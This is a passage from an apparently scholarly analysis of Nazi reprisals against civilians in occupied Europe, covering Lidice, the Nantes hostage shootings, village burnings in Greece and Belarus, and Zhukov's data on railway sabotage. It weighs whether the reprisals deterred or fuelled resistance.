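Hitler at first wanted to shoot 10,000 Czechs. Karl Hermann Frank, the senior SS commander in Prague, persuaded him not to, partly because Germany needed Czech industry. The reprisals were still enormous by the standards of western Europe. On 10 June the Germans shot 173 men at Lidice, sent the women to concentration camps and later gassed most of the children. The police had suspected a link between the village and the parachutists, but never established one. On 24 June the Germans destroyed Ležáky, which was linked to the parachutists through a resistance transmitter that had operated there, and shot all 33 adults.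 Before martial law ended in early July, courts martial condemned more than 1,300 other people to death, some merely for approving of the attack.

Meanwhile the police were hunting for the parachutists and had offered a huge reward. On 13 June Frank promised that anyone who came forward with information within five days would go unpunished. On 16 June Karel Čurda, a parachutist from another team who had been hiding at his mother's house, walked into Gestapo headquarters in Prague and betrayed the families who had sheltered his comrades. Two days later the police surrounded a Prague church where seven parachutists were hiding, including Gabčík and Kubiš, and all seven died.

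Čurda's betrayal fits Douglass's argument that indiscriminate terror can produce the information needed for selective violence. He seems to have been afraid for his family after Lidice, and Frank's offer gave him a way to protect them. But he also took the reward, and he knew far more than any ordinary villager, so his case doesn't show that destroying a village normally produces useful informers.

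The arrests continued for months. The police dismantled the remains of ÚVOD and its links with London and broke up the Communist leadership. In October the Germans killed more than 250 relatives and helpers of the parachutists at the Mauthausen concentration camp. Organised resistance stayed weak for about two years. Partisan warfare grew in the hills of Moravia only in the autumn of 1944, and Prague did not rise until May 1945.

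Much of this decline would probably have followed from the arrests even without Lidice. A network without leaders, radios or safe houses cannot organise much sabotage. Only one more team from London reached the country before the spring of 1944, so few new people arrived to rebuild the network. Fear must have made it harder to find replacements and hiding places, since the Germans could now kill a whole family for sheltering a parachutist. The effect of this fear on sabotage is very hard to measure, because organised sabotage was already too low before Heydrich's death to fall much further, and the slow work and bad workmanship that Czech workers favoured were difficult to distinguish from ordinary inefficiency.

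### Conditions the two cases shared

During the quiet period, the Germans and their local partners had fairly firm control of both territories. Serbia had German troops, Nedić's forces and the Bulgarians, while the Protectorate had a dense police network and a Czech administration that mostly kept working. This allowed the Germans to follow terror with arrests and surveillance. In October 1941 the Germans had no such control over western Serbia, and the terror did not stop the rising.

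The resisters also had little outside help. Allied armies were far away, the Soviet Union could not yet supply the resisters, and Britain could send only a few agents. In 1942 it was still quite possible that Germany would win the war, so waiting was a reasonable choice for opponents of the occupation. Both countries had moderate resistance leaders who already preferred to wait, and fear of reprisals strengthened that preference.

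The two cases differed in how far people could protect themselves by obeying. Czech armaments workers who did their jobs had a good chance of being left alone, despite the massacre at Lidice. In Serbia in the autumn of 1941, obedience offered far less protection, and none to Jewish men. The risk to most other Serbs fell in the spring of 1942, when executions became rare. The evidence of deterrence in Serbia is strongest for that period, but the army had already defeated the rising by then.

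## Where did German reprisals increase resistance?

The best evidence that German reprisals drove people into the resistance comes from Greece, where men whose houses the Germans had burned often had nowhere else to go. The evidence from France, Denmark and Ukraine is weaker. Reprisals failed to stop attacks in France and Denmark, but that does not mean they caused new ones, a distinction that accounts of the occupation often miss. Resistance also grew across most of Europe after 1942 for reasons that had little to do with reprisals.

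### The killing of Karl Hotz

French Communists began attacking German soldiers in August 1941, two months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. General Ernst von Schaumburg, who commanded the Paris garrison, threatened to execute French prisoners after the next attack, with the number depending on how serious it was. Within 24 hours, a steel cable stretched across a street in the suburb of Puteaux overturned a car full of German soldiers, according to the American magazine Time.

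The Germans shot their first hostages in September, in fairly small groups. Poulhès (2021), in *Les exécutions d'otages en France (septembre 1941-octobre 1943)*, records three shot on 6 September for an attack that only slightly wounded a soldier, then ten on 16 September and twelve on 20 September.

On 20 October two Communists from Paris shot at two German officers near the cathedral in Nantes. They killed Lieutenant Colonel Karl Hotz, the city's military governor, without knowing who he was. Hotz had lived in Nantes before the war and got on well with its leading citizens. The mayor and the prefect offered the Germans their condolences, but Hitler demanded immediate executions.

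Two days later the Germans shot 48 prisoners, 27 at Châteaubriant, 16 in Nantes and five near Paris. The men at Châteaubriant were almost all Communists or trade unionists close to the party, and most came from the Paris region. The group in Nantes was more mixed and included war veterans, several of whom had helped prisoners of war escape. On 24 October the Germans shot another 50 men near Bordeaux for the killing of a German official there.

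These executions did restrain one part of the resistance. In a broadcast reported by Time, General Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French in London, asked his countrymen not to kill Germans "in the present circumstances" and to stop work for five minutes instead. Like Milorg in Norway, he had an interest in saving his supporters for an Allied landing. The Communists did not take orders from him and kept attacking.

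### Stülpnagel's objections

The military commander in France, General Otto von Stülpnagel, thought mass executions were a mistake. The High Command had already allowed him not to apply Keitel's order of September 1941 in full. After the killings in Nantes and Bordeaux, Hitler wanted 50 more hostages shot for each one unless the Germans caught the culprits. Stülpnagel told his superiors in Berlin that the attackers were small groups that moved from place to place, that most French people did not support them, and that shooting hostages only embittered the population. He said he had warned against using "Polish methods" in France. At the end of October he was able to announce that the second round of executions was suspended, and he appealed to the French to help with the investigations.

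Stülpnagel objected to mass executions because he thought they were ineffective, but the alternative he proposed, mass deportation, was also a reprisal against bystanders. In December, after more attacks, he announced a huge fine on Jews, the deportation of "Judeo-Bolshevik criminals" and the execution of 100 hostages. The Germans shot 95 men on 15 December, 49 of them Jews. *The Escalation of German Reprisal Policy in Occupied France, 1941-42* describes how Stülpnagel's wish to limit executions and rely on deportation brought him into conflict with Berlin and led him to resign in February 1942. His cousin Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel replaced him, and reprisal policy changed little. The first train of Jewish deportees left France for Auschwitz in March.

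Stülpnagel's argument about who carried out the attacks was strong. If a few mobile teams were responsible, the people of Nantes could neither restrain nor name them. Deporting Jews was even less likely to influence the attackers, for the same reason that shooting Jewish prisoners did not influence the Partisans in Serbia. He may also have been right that executions embittered people, but that does not mean they joined resistance groups.

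### Attacks in France in 1942

If executions had deterred the Communists, attacks should have fallen in the first half of 1942. Between January and May the Germans shot 251 hostages in the territory under the military commander, nine of them for an attack in December 1941. The table, based on Poulhès's list, groups the other 242 by the month of the attack that led to their deaths.

| Month of attack, 1942 | Attacks, or series of attacks, answered with executions | Hostages shot for them |
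|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 29 |
| February | 3 | 50 |
| March | 1 | 12 |
| April | 8 | 79 |
| May | 6 | 72 |

The list includes only attacks for which the Germans shot hostages, so the rise in April could partly reflect a harsher policy. The new commander had arrived in late February, and he and the authorities in Berlin negotiated the number of hostages each time. Still, there is no sign in the list that attacks were dying out. Le Havre appears four times. The Germans shot 19 hostages on 31 March for an attack there in February, and the next attack in the city came two days later. At Moult-Argences in Normandy, an attack on 1 May came the day after the Germans shot 24 hostages for an earlier one there.

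How the Germans carried out these executions probably weakened any deterrent effect. They had stopped publishing the hostages' names after Nantes, and in early 1942 they stopped publishing the execution notices too. They also spread the shootings over 25 dates and 24 places. In reprisal for the first Moult-Argences attack, they shot 24 hostages at ten sites, but only two of the hostages at Caen, the nearest city. People near the scene of the attack might not have known that anyone had been shot for it. Poulhès's *Executions of hostages in France in the first half of 1942* suggests that the military command was trying to maintain a strong effect while staying relatively moderate, and that these aims contradicted each other.

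The SS and security police, who took charge of repression in June, tried to make the threat more personal. They suspended hostage executions, and on 10 July they threatened the families of resisters. After a deadly attack at a Paris stadium on 5 August, Hitler demanded a response that would set an example. On 11 August the Germans shot 88 hostages, all at the same fort near Paris, to make the operation more terrifying. The dead included the father of Pierre Georges, who had shot the first German officer in Paris a year earlier, and a brother of the Communist Party leader, Maurice Thorez.

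This threatened the attackers far more directly than most earlier reprisals. In the earlier formula, w should be very high for a saboteur's own father. But the attacks continued. In September the Germans decided to shoot two hostages for every German killed or wounded since 11 August, which came to 116 hostages. Attacks had therefore killed or wounded 58 Germans in less than six weeks. The Germans shot the 116 on 21 September and executed no more hostages for over a year.

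Reprisals clearly failed to stop the Communist attacks, but it is much harder to show that they led to more attacks. The attacks had begun before the Germans shot any hostages, and the war in the east gave the party a separate reason to attack. A historian would need evidence that the executions brought in new attackers or led existing groups to attack more often.

The effect on ordinary French people is also disputed. Gilbert Brustlein, who shot Hotz, said fifty years later that the killing had ignited the resistance in western France. The historian Robert Gildea argues instead that it showed people the madness of armed resistance and the benefits of not upsetting the Germans. Another historian, Thomas Laub, thinks the events of late 1941 convinced the French that neither resistance nor collaboration made sense, so half-hearted cooperation gave way to "sullen acquiescence". This would have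 harmed the Germans, who depended on French officials. But the French police went on helping them, and had arrested most of the hostages shot on 11 August.

Many French people blamed the resistance for the violence. Kalyvas cites letters opened in the Montpellier region in December 1943 by the Vichy authorities, who governed France in collaboration with Germany. Of 4,352 letters that mentioned acts Vichy classed as terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Some writers must have suspected that officials read their post, so opinion was probably less one-sided than these figures suggest. In the summer of 1944, a resident of Saint-Amand, in central France, complained that resistance fighters had acted one day and left the town to suffer the consequences the next.

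### Burned villages in Greece

In Greece the Germans often burned whole villages, which gave men a practical reason to join the guerrillas, whether or not they were angry. A man who had lost his house and winter stores needed food and shelter, and the bands in the mountains could offer some of both. Doris Condit, who studied the Greek guerrilla war for the US Army, concluded in 1961 that burning villages left many men with little choice but to join. Kalyvas relies on this finding when he calls German reprisals a failure. Condit also thought the reprisals destroyed much of the advantage of siding with the Germans, because pro-German Greeks and their relatives suffered as much as anyone else. Some partisan leaders, including the official who refused to cancel the ambush at Malandreni, expected people from burned villages to join them.

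Other reports from the time suggest that reprisals weakened support for the resistance. British agents in Greece reported that reprisals were making the guerrillas less popular. In an internal report dated October 1944, Communists wrote that the inhabitants of Markopoulo had supported the partisans but "began to turn against us" after the Germans destroyed the village. This is strong evidence because the Communists had no obvious reason to invent bad news for their own party. Historians of the occupation have also found that reprisals intimidated people, but only locally and to a limited extent.

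A reprisal could have driven some villagers to join the partisans and turned others in the same village against them. For example, if the Germans burned 60 houses, 20 young men might leave for the mountains while their parents blamed the partisans, whose ambush had provoked the reprisal. The partisans would have gained 20 fighters but lost a source of food and information. Condit described the recruitment and the Markopoulo report described the resentment, so neither alone gives the overall result.

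Whether reprisals increased resistance probably also depended on how close the Germans were. In June 1944 a British officer reported that the Security Battalions, Greek units that fought for the Germans in the Peloponnese, had lost their popularity in the mountains, but that people on the coast and in the large towns saw them as the lesser evil. A homeless man in the mountains could join the guerrillas fairly easily, whereas a man in a garrison town would have had to get past the Germans first.

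In a study of a region in northern Greece, cited by Kalyvas, Antoniou found that the share of a village's men who joined the Communist-led resistance rose almost perfectly with distance from the town where the occupying side had its main base. The Communist vote in 1936 was a poor predictor. If distance explains nearly all the variation, reprisals can have added little of their own in that region, unless the Germans also burned more villages farther from their base. A better test would compare burned and unburned villages at the same distance.

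German records are a poor source for this question. Soldiers assumed that any man they found in a guerrilla area was a guerrilla, so they usually reported many more guerrilla casualties than the partisans announced. A reprisal that killed farmers could therefore appear in the records as a victory over a large guerrilla band.

In Athens, German patrols sometimes shot the first 50 people to come along a street where a German soldier had died. Greek psychiatrists reported in 1947 that terror had left most of the city's people paralysed by the expectation of some unknown misfortune. Their study suggests that unpredictable violence can make people passive for a time, even when it gives them no incentive to obey.

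Burning villages seems very likely to have added recruits to the Greek guerrillas, especially in the mountains. It is less clear that it increased sabotage. Blowing up a viaduct requires explosives and people who know how to use them, and a band that gained 20 hungry men might still have lacked both.

### Denmark's unadmitted reprisals

The Germans treated Denmark much more mildly than Greece. A Danish government stayed in office until August 1943, when the Germans took direct control after a wave of strikes and sabotage. Danish historians usually count roughly a hundred acts of industrial sabotage in 1942 and nearly a thousand in 1943.

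The Germans turned to secret reprisals in Denmark at the end of 1943. On 4 January 1944 a German-run squad, later known as the Peter group, murdered Kaj Munk, a pastor and one of the country's best-known playwrights. This was the first of the "clearing murders", in which the group killed popular Danes after the resistance killed a soldier or an informer. Hitler wanted several Danes killed for each German, but in practice the ratio was about one to one. The group usually shot its victims in the street, so that nobody would feel safe. It killed four doctors in Odense alone, since doctors went out to patients at all hours and were easy to find. About 100 people died in these murders.

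The group also blew up cinemas, newspaper offices, factories and other Danish property in response to sabotage. Danes called this "schalburgtage", after the Schalburg Corps, a Danish unit under the SS.

The Germans did not admit responsibility for any of this, which made the threat harder for people to understand. The German authorities therefore required newspapers to print reports of the resistance's killings next to reports of the clearing murders, so that readers could see the connection without an announcement. A deniable reprisal can therefore communicate a threat, as long as it follows the provocation quickly and people can recognise the pattern.

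Assurance is much harder to offer with such a reprisal, because an occupier that denies committing the murders cannot promise to end them if the resistance stops. Danes also had no list of hostages and no deadline, so they had nothing to negotiate about. A doctor in Odense could do very little to reduce the risk of being the next victim. Secrecy let the Germans avoid public executions, which Hitler thought created martyrs, but the murder of a famous writer was almost certain to create one anyway.

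The clearest backlash came in Copenhagen in the summer of 1944. On 22 June saboteurs blew up a weapons factory in the city. The Germans responded with executions, an evening curfew and bombings, including one at the Tivoli amusement park. On 26 June workers at the city's largest shipyard went home early, saying the curfew meant they needed the afternoon to tend their allotments. Other workers followed, and by the end of the month the whole city was on strike. German troops surrounded it and cut off its water, gas and electricity. About 100 people died before the strike ended in early July. The Germans relaxed the curfew and took the Schalburg Corps off the streets.

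Here, collective punishment increased resistance within days. The workers had not been on strike before, and they said they were striking over the curfew. But they were responding to several measures at once, most of them public, so little can be inferred from the strike about the effect of the secret murders on their own. The strike was also a mass protest, which put the strikers at some risk but did not require any of them to commit sabotage.

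The big increase in sabotage came in 1943, before the first clearing murder, so the murders cannot have caused it. Industrial sabotage stayed at a similar level in 1944. Attacks on railways became much more common in the last winter of the war, because the Allies wanted to delay German troops moving south from Norway. Secret reprisals did not reduce sabotage by much, if at all.

### The warning at Baranivka

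A German officer in occupied Ukraine predicted how reprisals would backfire. Truman Anderson, the historian who studied the Baranivka reprisal of November 1941 in most detail, quotes his reasoning. If troops merely shot some uninvolved residents and left, the officer thought, the villagers would lose most or all of their interest in finding the partisans and might well help them more. His warning fits Kalyvas's argument that informers need protection after the soldiers leave, and it shows that some officers understood this in the first months of the war in the east.

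The Germans shot ten men at Baranivka anyway, and then used the village as a warning to others. Kosyk's *The Third Reich and Ukraine* reproduces their proclamation. In it, the Germans announced that their troops had burned Baranivka, burned the village of Obukhivka and shot its population, and shot many go-betweens elsewhere. They asked whether readers wanted the same fate, and threatened death for anyone who sheltered, supplied or concealed the "bandits".

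Under the proclamation, people could supposedly stay safe by refusing to help partisans. Obukhivka undermined that assurance, because if the Germans shot the whole population there, they also shot people who had never helped partisans. But Anderson finds that the army in this part of Ukraine, unlike the army in Belarus, tended to limit its reprisals to places where partisans were active. A village could therefore expect to improve its chances of avoiding reprisals by keeping partisans away.

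Events after the reprisal do not clearly support the officer's warning. The partisans were a minor problem for the German army in Ukraine in 1941, and the Germans boasted in the proclamation that their troops had just destroyed several groups. Many villagers also cooperated with the Germans. In the area Anderson studied, the number of people the Germans killed after neighbours denounced them as partisans was comparable to the toll of two major massacres. Some villagers blamed the partisans for the reprisals.

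These denunciations may have come from fear, but other explanations are possible. Ukrainian peasants had suffered terribly under Soviet collectivisation, and some hated the party officials who led many partisan groups. Others may have used the Germans to settle private quarrels. Anderson concluded in another study that indiscriminate violence in modern wars has mainly aggravated insurgencies and left bitter memories. That may be right over several years, but Baranivka is weak evidence for it. There were few partisans there, and the Soviet partisan movement later grew mostly in the great forests further north.

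### Why resistance grew after 1942

Resistance became much stronger in most of occupied Europe in 1943 and 1944. In the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, partisans increasingly attacked local collaborators and German supply lines, despite what EHNE calls draconian measures. Anger at reprisals may have contributed to this growth, but at least three other changes happened at about the same time.

As Germany began to lose the war, with its defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943 and Italy's surrender that September, joining the resistance looked less suicidal and working for the Germans looked more dangerous. Mihailović's attacks on Serbian railways and Milorg's turn to sabotage both followed changes in the wider war.

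The Germans also took millions of people to work in Germany. A young man who received a labour summons had to go, hide or find someone to protect him. In France, many men hid in the countryside to escape the labour draft of February 1943, and some joined the maquis, the rural resistance bands. Their motive was much like that of Condit's homeless Greeks, but no reprisal had caused it.

Finally, the resisters received better weapons. Britain dropped more arms and explosives as aircraft became available, and the Soviet Union sent its partisans increasing amounts of supplies. People who were willing to fight in 1941 might have lacked the means until 1943.

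Of the 800 hostages whom the Germans shot in France, 750 were dead by the end of September 1942, but the maquis grew mainly in 1943, after the labour draft. Anger at the shootings could have taken months to turn into resistance, but the draft fits the dates much better. In Denmark, sabotage rose steeply in 1943 without mass reprisals or a labour draft, so resistance could grow without severe reprisals. German defeats and British explosives are the more likely causes there.

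The dates are less helpful in Greece and the Soviet Union, where reprisals, labour round-ups and German defeats overlapped. When German troops surrounded a partisan area and sent the surviving villagers to factories in Germany, a man who escaped to the forest was avoiding both a reprisal and forced labour. The historian H. R. Kedward similarly thinks that in France, reprisals and indiscriminate round-ups together put people under great pressure to seek refuge with the maquis.

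The shortage of German troops could also explain the growth of the Soviet partisans. According to figures Kalyvas cites, the army could spare fewer than 1,700 men to police one area of 43,000 square miles with over 1,500 settlements, and it used only 300 of them to hunt partisans. A German security division reported in 1943 that partisans reoccupied cleared areas as soon as the troops left. Partisans could have taken over most of this territory even if the Germans had never burned a village, because so few troops were there to stop them.

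Individual histories can show that reprisals drove some people to resist. Dutch Paris Blog, a site about a wartime escape line, says German reprisals pushed the actress Audrey Hepburn's family in the Netherlands into resistance. Its author also thinks that hostage shootings probably held other resisters back. People who held back are much harder to count because they usually left no record of deciding against joining, while resisters often explained after the war why they had joined. Collections of such accounts therefore tend to make reprisals look more counterproductive than they were.

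Historians can say with some confidence that reprisals added recruits in Greece and the Soviet Union, but not whether they added a twentieth of the partisans or a third. To work that out, they would need lists of recruits with the dates each one joined, of any reprisal in the home village, and of any labour summons.

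## Did railway sabotage bring fewer reprisals than attacks on soldiers?

In German-occupied Belarus, reprisals tended to fall after partisans derailed trains and to rise sharply after they destroyed a German garrison. The political scientist Yuri Zhukov found this pattern in records of several thousand derailments and burned villages (*External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, World Politics, January 2017). He argues that the Germans held back after railway sabotage because they needed local people to repair the line and had fewer troops to spare for reprisals.

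Zhukov studied how sabotage changed reprisals, whereas most of the evidence so far has concerned the reverse effect. The results therefore cannot show whether burning villages deterred attacks on railways. They do offer some evidence on whether the Germans carried out their threats, which matters because people are not deterred by threats they expect to be empty.

Besides its soldiers, Belarus lost between 1 and 1.4 million people under the occupation, almost all of them civilians, according to Review of Democracy's *Ambiguous Tests of Loyalty* (2022). Zhukov uses an older figure of 1.6 million civilians. The violence was very uneven. In the district of Liozno the Germans destroyed 210 villages and killed 8,097 people. In Stowbtsy, which had a similar population, terrain and position on the railway network, they destroyed 12 villages and killed 349 people.

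### Why supplies might matter

Kalyvas found indiscriminate violence puzzling because an occupier needs local cooperation. Zhukov answers that some occupiers need much less of it than others. An army that gets its food, fuel, ammunition and men from home can survive in a district where everyone hates it. It still needs local informers, whom it can't replace from outside, but it can make up for poor information by killing more people. The killing drives away the remaining informers and makes the army depend even more on terror.

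Cutting a supply line can disrupt reprisals in several ways. Units short of fuel and ammunition cannot mount as many raids. Soldiers have to guard and repair the track, and in the second half of 1942 about a tenth of German ground troops on the Eastern Front were protecting lines of communication. The occupier also needs more local labour and timber, so it loses useful workers when it kills villagers. Killing soldiers disrupts reprisals much less as long as the army can replace them, and it gives the survivors a reason to retaliate.

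The labour argument applies only where local people can replace what the army has lost. Villagers can clear wreckage and cut timber but cannot make spare parts for tanks. If sabotage cuts off only specialised equipment, Zhukov expects reprisals to fall solely because the army becomes weaker.

Zhukov (2017) also sets out a mathematical model in a supplement to the article. It divides the population into supporters of the occupier, supporters of the rebels and neutral civilians. The occupier's side grows or shrinks at the rate

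μC + (1 − d)α − ρθ − u

Here C is the number of neutral civilians and μ is the rate at which they join the occupier. The occupier's outside support is α, and d is the share of it that the rebels cut off. The rebels' violence is ρ, θ is the share of it that hits its intended targets, and u is the rate of natural deaths. If the rebels cut off half of the outside support, for example, d is 0.5 and the second term falls by half.

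Without outside support, the occupier can win only if it inflicts more selective violence than the rebels do. With enough outside support, it can win despite poor information, unless d rises above a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the occupier's force shrinks, and so does its capacity for violence. The model therefore supports the argument about shortages better than the argument about labour. It has no term for repair work, and its occupier grows weaker but no more careful with civilians.

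### Slavnoe and the dispute over burning villages

The best evidence for the labour argument comes from Slavnoe, a railway junction between Orsha and Borisov. In August 1942 partisans destroyed the junction, including its passenger building and water tower. The next day Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, commander of Army Group Centre, summoned General Johann-Georg Richert, commander of the 286th Security Division. Kluge said he had strict orders to burn all the villages near the junction, along a line of about 137 kilometres.

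Richert objected that the army would lose its quarters, that the people would go over to the partisans, and that the army needed them to clear the track. Kluge agreed and persuaded the high command to spare the villages. However, the Germans still carried out an order to shoot 100 people. They had not identified most of the attackers, so the victims included people who had nothing to do with the raid.

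This account comes from Richert's own testimony at a Soviet war crimes trial in Minsk in January 1946, a poor setting for establishing the truth. *Der Minsker-Prozess* (Zeidler 2025) describes confessions that seemed rehearsed and defence lawyers who never challenged the facts. Such trials also typically placed the real guilt higher up, and Richert's story of a brutal order from above fits that pattern. The prosecutor was demanding the death penalty for all 18 defendants, so Richert had good reason to present himself as a moderating influence. But he also admitted that the Germans had shot 100 people, and the prosecution had little to gain from inventing a story in which two German commanders saved villages.

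Other evidence shows Kluge opposed such burnings. Hitler and Himmler wanted an empty zone along the railways, and Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, ordered his troops to burn all villages near sabotaged track. Kluge and Max von Schenckendorff, who commanded the army group's rear area, protested that this would leave Russian railway workers homeless and drive them to the partisans. In 1943 Kluge argued that the Germans had to win the Russian people's cooperation because "force is not enough".

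Air force units, whose operations depended less on the railways, readily followed Göring's order, and the SS killing squads were similarly harsh. The army, which depended on the railways most, objected most strongly. Zhukov's theory predicts this pattern, although the SS squads also had a different mission, which was to exterminate people. The army had more troops in Belarus than the air force or the SS, so its policy had the greatest effect on villagers.

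The army's restraint was very limited. Army Group Centre's policy was to burn every village within four kilometres of a partisan attack on its soldiers. At Slavnoe, the Germans had shot the inmates of the Jewish ghetto in March 1942, five months before the raid, according to Yad Vashem's *Murder Story of Slavnoye Jews in Glinniki*.

### Counting derailments and burned villages

To find out whether Slavnoe was typical, Zhukov divided Belarus into its 192 wartime districts and recorded events in each by month. The Belarusian state archives list 8,526 villages that the occupiers destroyed, with the number of people killed and houses burned in each. Zhukov could map 7,967 of them. Partisan records gave dates and locations for 7,917 derailments. Zhukov measured attacks on soldiers by counting the German garrisons that the partisans destroyed.

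In a simple comparison, districts where partisans derailed trains but destroyed no garrison had about 65 killings each in the month before the derailments and 43 in the month after. Killings rose from 97 to 261 where partisans destroyed a garrison but derailed no trains, and from about 26 to 31 where they did neither. People in the districts with derailments were therefore still in more danger than people in quiet districts, and some of the fall in killings there may be a return to normal after an unusually violent month.

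Zhukov then used a regression to estimate the link between partisan attacks and reprisals, holding constant the size of the Jewish population, distance from the front, terrain, access to railways, earlier reprisals and lasting differences between regions. Ten derailments in a district were associated with about 14 fewer burned houses the following month, and each destroyed garrison with about 19 more. Districts where the partisans attacked only railways had 69 per cent fewer killings than districts where they attacked only garrisons.

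Living near a railway did not in itself protect people. The Germans killed more people near the main junctions, and Zhukov found less violence only where partisans had recently damaged the line. Far more people died in districts with large Jewish communities, whatever the partisans did there.

Another problem is that fighting at the front influenced when sabotage happened, and sabotage could in turn influence the fighting. Zhukov dealt with this by giving less weight to derailments that the model could easily have predicted, for example because a major battle was under way, and more weight to surprising ones. The table shows the estimated change in the month after each kind of attack.

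| Outcome in the following month | After derailments | After the destruction of a garrison |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | 45% fewer | 136% more |
| Houses burned | 45% fewer | 234% more |
| Reprisals | 19% fewer | 65% more |

The estimates for garrisons are much less precise. The increase in killings could plausibly be anything from 79 to 211 per cent, while the decrease after derailments probably lies between 38 and 52 per cent. Each additional month with derailments was associated with a further drop of about 3 per cent in burned houses, but had no clear effect on killings.

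This method can correct only for things that Zhukov measured, and the data do not include the number of German troops in each district. Partisans may have derailed more trains where the Germans were already too weak to carry out many reprisals.

### The Rail War of August 1943

One large operation, the Rail War, allowed a closer comparison. Belarusian partisans derailed 1,286 trains in August 1943, during the Battle of Kursk. Their headquarters in Moscow chose which sections of railway to attack based on their importance to the battle, hundreds of kilometres away, and did not formally consider the danger to local villagers.

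Zhukov matched 507 villages near a derailment with 507 that had none nearby, then compared how much reprisals changed in the two groups. The villages in each pair were in the same district and were similar in factors such as railway access and distance from the front. Relative to the other villages, those near derailments had the equivalent of about 7 fewer deaths and 28 fewer burned homes each over three months, and about 13 fewer deaths and 42 fewer burned homes over six months. The reduction therefore lasted longer than a short pause to repair the track.

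In the three months before the operation, however, about five people per village had died near the future derailments, compared with about one in the other villages. Deaths near the derailments could not fall by seven from five, so part of the result must come from an increase in killings in the other villages. If these averages cover the same villages and months as the main estimate, the villages near derailments ended up with only about three fewer deaths each than the others. The remaining four of the seven reflect the earlier gap between the two groups.

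This matters because if the Germans had already destroyed several villages near the track in the spring, they had fewer left to destroy in the autumn, and killings there would have fallen even without any sabotage. The earlier gap was about 2,100 deaths across the 507 villages, which a few large massacres could account for. A difference of three deaths per village would still be important, but the figure of seven probably overstates the effect of the derailments.

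The increase in the comparison villages may also mean that the Germans spared villages whose labour they needed and burned others in the same district instead. Zhukov doubts this and cites Slavnoe, where the Germans spared the neighbouring villages but shot people in Slavnoe itself, but one episode from a year earlier cannot rule it out. The results for whole districts are better evidence against it, because moving reprisals within a district would not reduce the district's total. The Germans could still have moved them to other districts.

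### Was it the railway that made the difference?

The contrast between railways and soldiers depends on very few attacks on garrisons. They averaged about 0.01 per district per month, or roughly 90 across the whole occupation, compared with thousands of derailments. The count also excludes ambushes and shootings that killed a few soldiers without destroying a garrison, so Zhukov's results provide little direct evidence about the most common kind of attack on German soldiers.

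Zhukov acknowledges that destroying a garrison takes many more people than mining a railway line. A destroyed garrison is therefore a sign that a large partisan force is nearby, which could bring a major German operation with heavy civilian losses. The Germans burned many villages in Belarus during such operations, and the archive's list of destroyed villages may include these alongside villages burned in reprisal for particular attacks. The Germans may therefore have been responding to the size of the partisan force as much as to its choice of target.

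German rules may also explain part of the difference. Keitel's execution ratio and Army Group Centre's four-kilometre rule were both responses to attacks on soldiers. Officers following these rules would have killed more people after such attacks even if they had needed no labour. But the rules cannot easily explain why reprisals fell after derailments, especially when Göring had ordered his troops to burn nearby villages.

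Zhukov defends the matching of attacks to reprisals by arguing that partisan units normally stayed in their home districts, so the local garrison knew whom to blame. Yet the same article states that partisans sabotaged railways at an average distance of 70 to 100 kilometres from their camps, which was more than the width of most districts. If the saboteurs often came from elsewhere, the Germans may have carried out fewer reprisals partly because they did not know which villages had helped, in which case the difficulty of identifying culprits would, unusually, have protected civilians.

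The Soviet records are another possible source of error. Zhukov points out that they were internal military reports, which also described drunkenness and abuse of civilians. If the archives had released only documents that flattered the partisans, they would hardly have included evidence that attacks on garrisons led to massacres. This is a good argument against deliberate selection, but partisans may also have exaggerated to their superiors. During the Rail War they had quotas for rails destroyed. If a unit invented derailments in a quiet district, its reports would have made sabotage look safer for civilians than it was.

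It is fairly likely that the Germans responded less harshly to derailments than to the destruction of garrisons. It is less certain that derailments reduced reprisals below what they would otherwise have been. The reason they might have done so is even less certain, because Zhukov's data cannot separate the effect of the need for labour from that of the shortage of troops.

### When short supplies make an army more violent

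A study of Italy seems to reach the opposite conclusion about supplies. Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri (2019), in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, argue that armies kill more civilians when their supply lines are under strain. Soldiers on the move have no network of informers, fear that civilians will report their position, and have to seize food and fuel from people who may resist.

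The study divided Italy into 25-kilometre squares and compared the area the Germans retreated through in the summer of 1944 with northern areas far from the front. The retreat was associated with two to three additional civilian deaths per square each month. Killings near the front fell again once it stabilised in the autumn. An earlier retreat near Naples, in October 1943, suggests how a retreat could lead to killings. German soldiers near Caiazzo saw flares from a farmhouse close to their command post, and a lieutenant had 22 civilians shot on suspicion of signalling to the Allies.

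Costalli and colleagues measured the movement of the front, not railway sabotage, so their results do not directly contradict Zhukov's. Both studies could be right if an army's plans affect how it treats civilians. The Germans in Belarus in 1942 expected to keep using the line through Slavnoe and needed people there to repair it. Troops retreating through central Italy had little reason to spare the workers in a place they were about to lose. Cutting an army's supplies may therefore protect civilians where the army intends to stay but endanger them where it is about to leave.

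### What this means for the threat

The Germans threatened to burn villages beside damaged railway track in Belarus, but if Zhukov is right, the damage gave them a reason to keep the villagers alive. In the earlier formula, a bystander's chance of being killed would then be lower after an attack (q1) than without one (q0), making the term for bystanders negative. Concern for the villagers would become a reason to derail trains.

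This pattern could affect saboteurs' decisions only if they noticed it, and it was probably hard to see at the time. The Germans kept killing people near railways, and at Slavnoe they shot 100 even after the army had won the argument. A partisan who heard about those shootings would have had no obvious reason to think that attacking a railway was safe for people living nearby.

The partisans' leaders do not seem to have based their plans on the risk of reprisals. Zhukov finds that the headquarters in Moscow gave little weight to civilian safety, since its purpose was to stop supplies from reaching the front. On the night of 20 June 1944, just before the main Soviet offensive in Belarus, partisans derailed 147 trains. But local commanders could choose the exact spot for an explosion, and Zhukov thinks that experienced units may have learned to pick places where reprisals were less likely.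 If they did, the threat of reprisals changed where they attacked without necessarily preventing the attacks, and their choice of places made sabotage look safer in the data than it would have been elsewhere.

The protection that sabotage gave villagers depended on their usefulness to the Germans, which exposed them to other dangers. The Germans forced local people to clear forest and lay barbed wire beside the track and, from 1941, to guard it. An occupier that didn't need this labour would have had less reason to spare them.

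## How did occupiers use civilians to protect railways?

Some occupiers put civilians on trains, where a saboteur's mine would kill them without anyone having to order a reprisal. This avoided a problem with threatening to burn a village after a derailment, which was that the army still had to decide whether to carry out the threat. It might need the villagers to clear the track, as Kluge and Richert did at Slavnoe, or its officers might disagree over how many people to punish.

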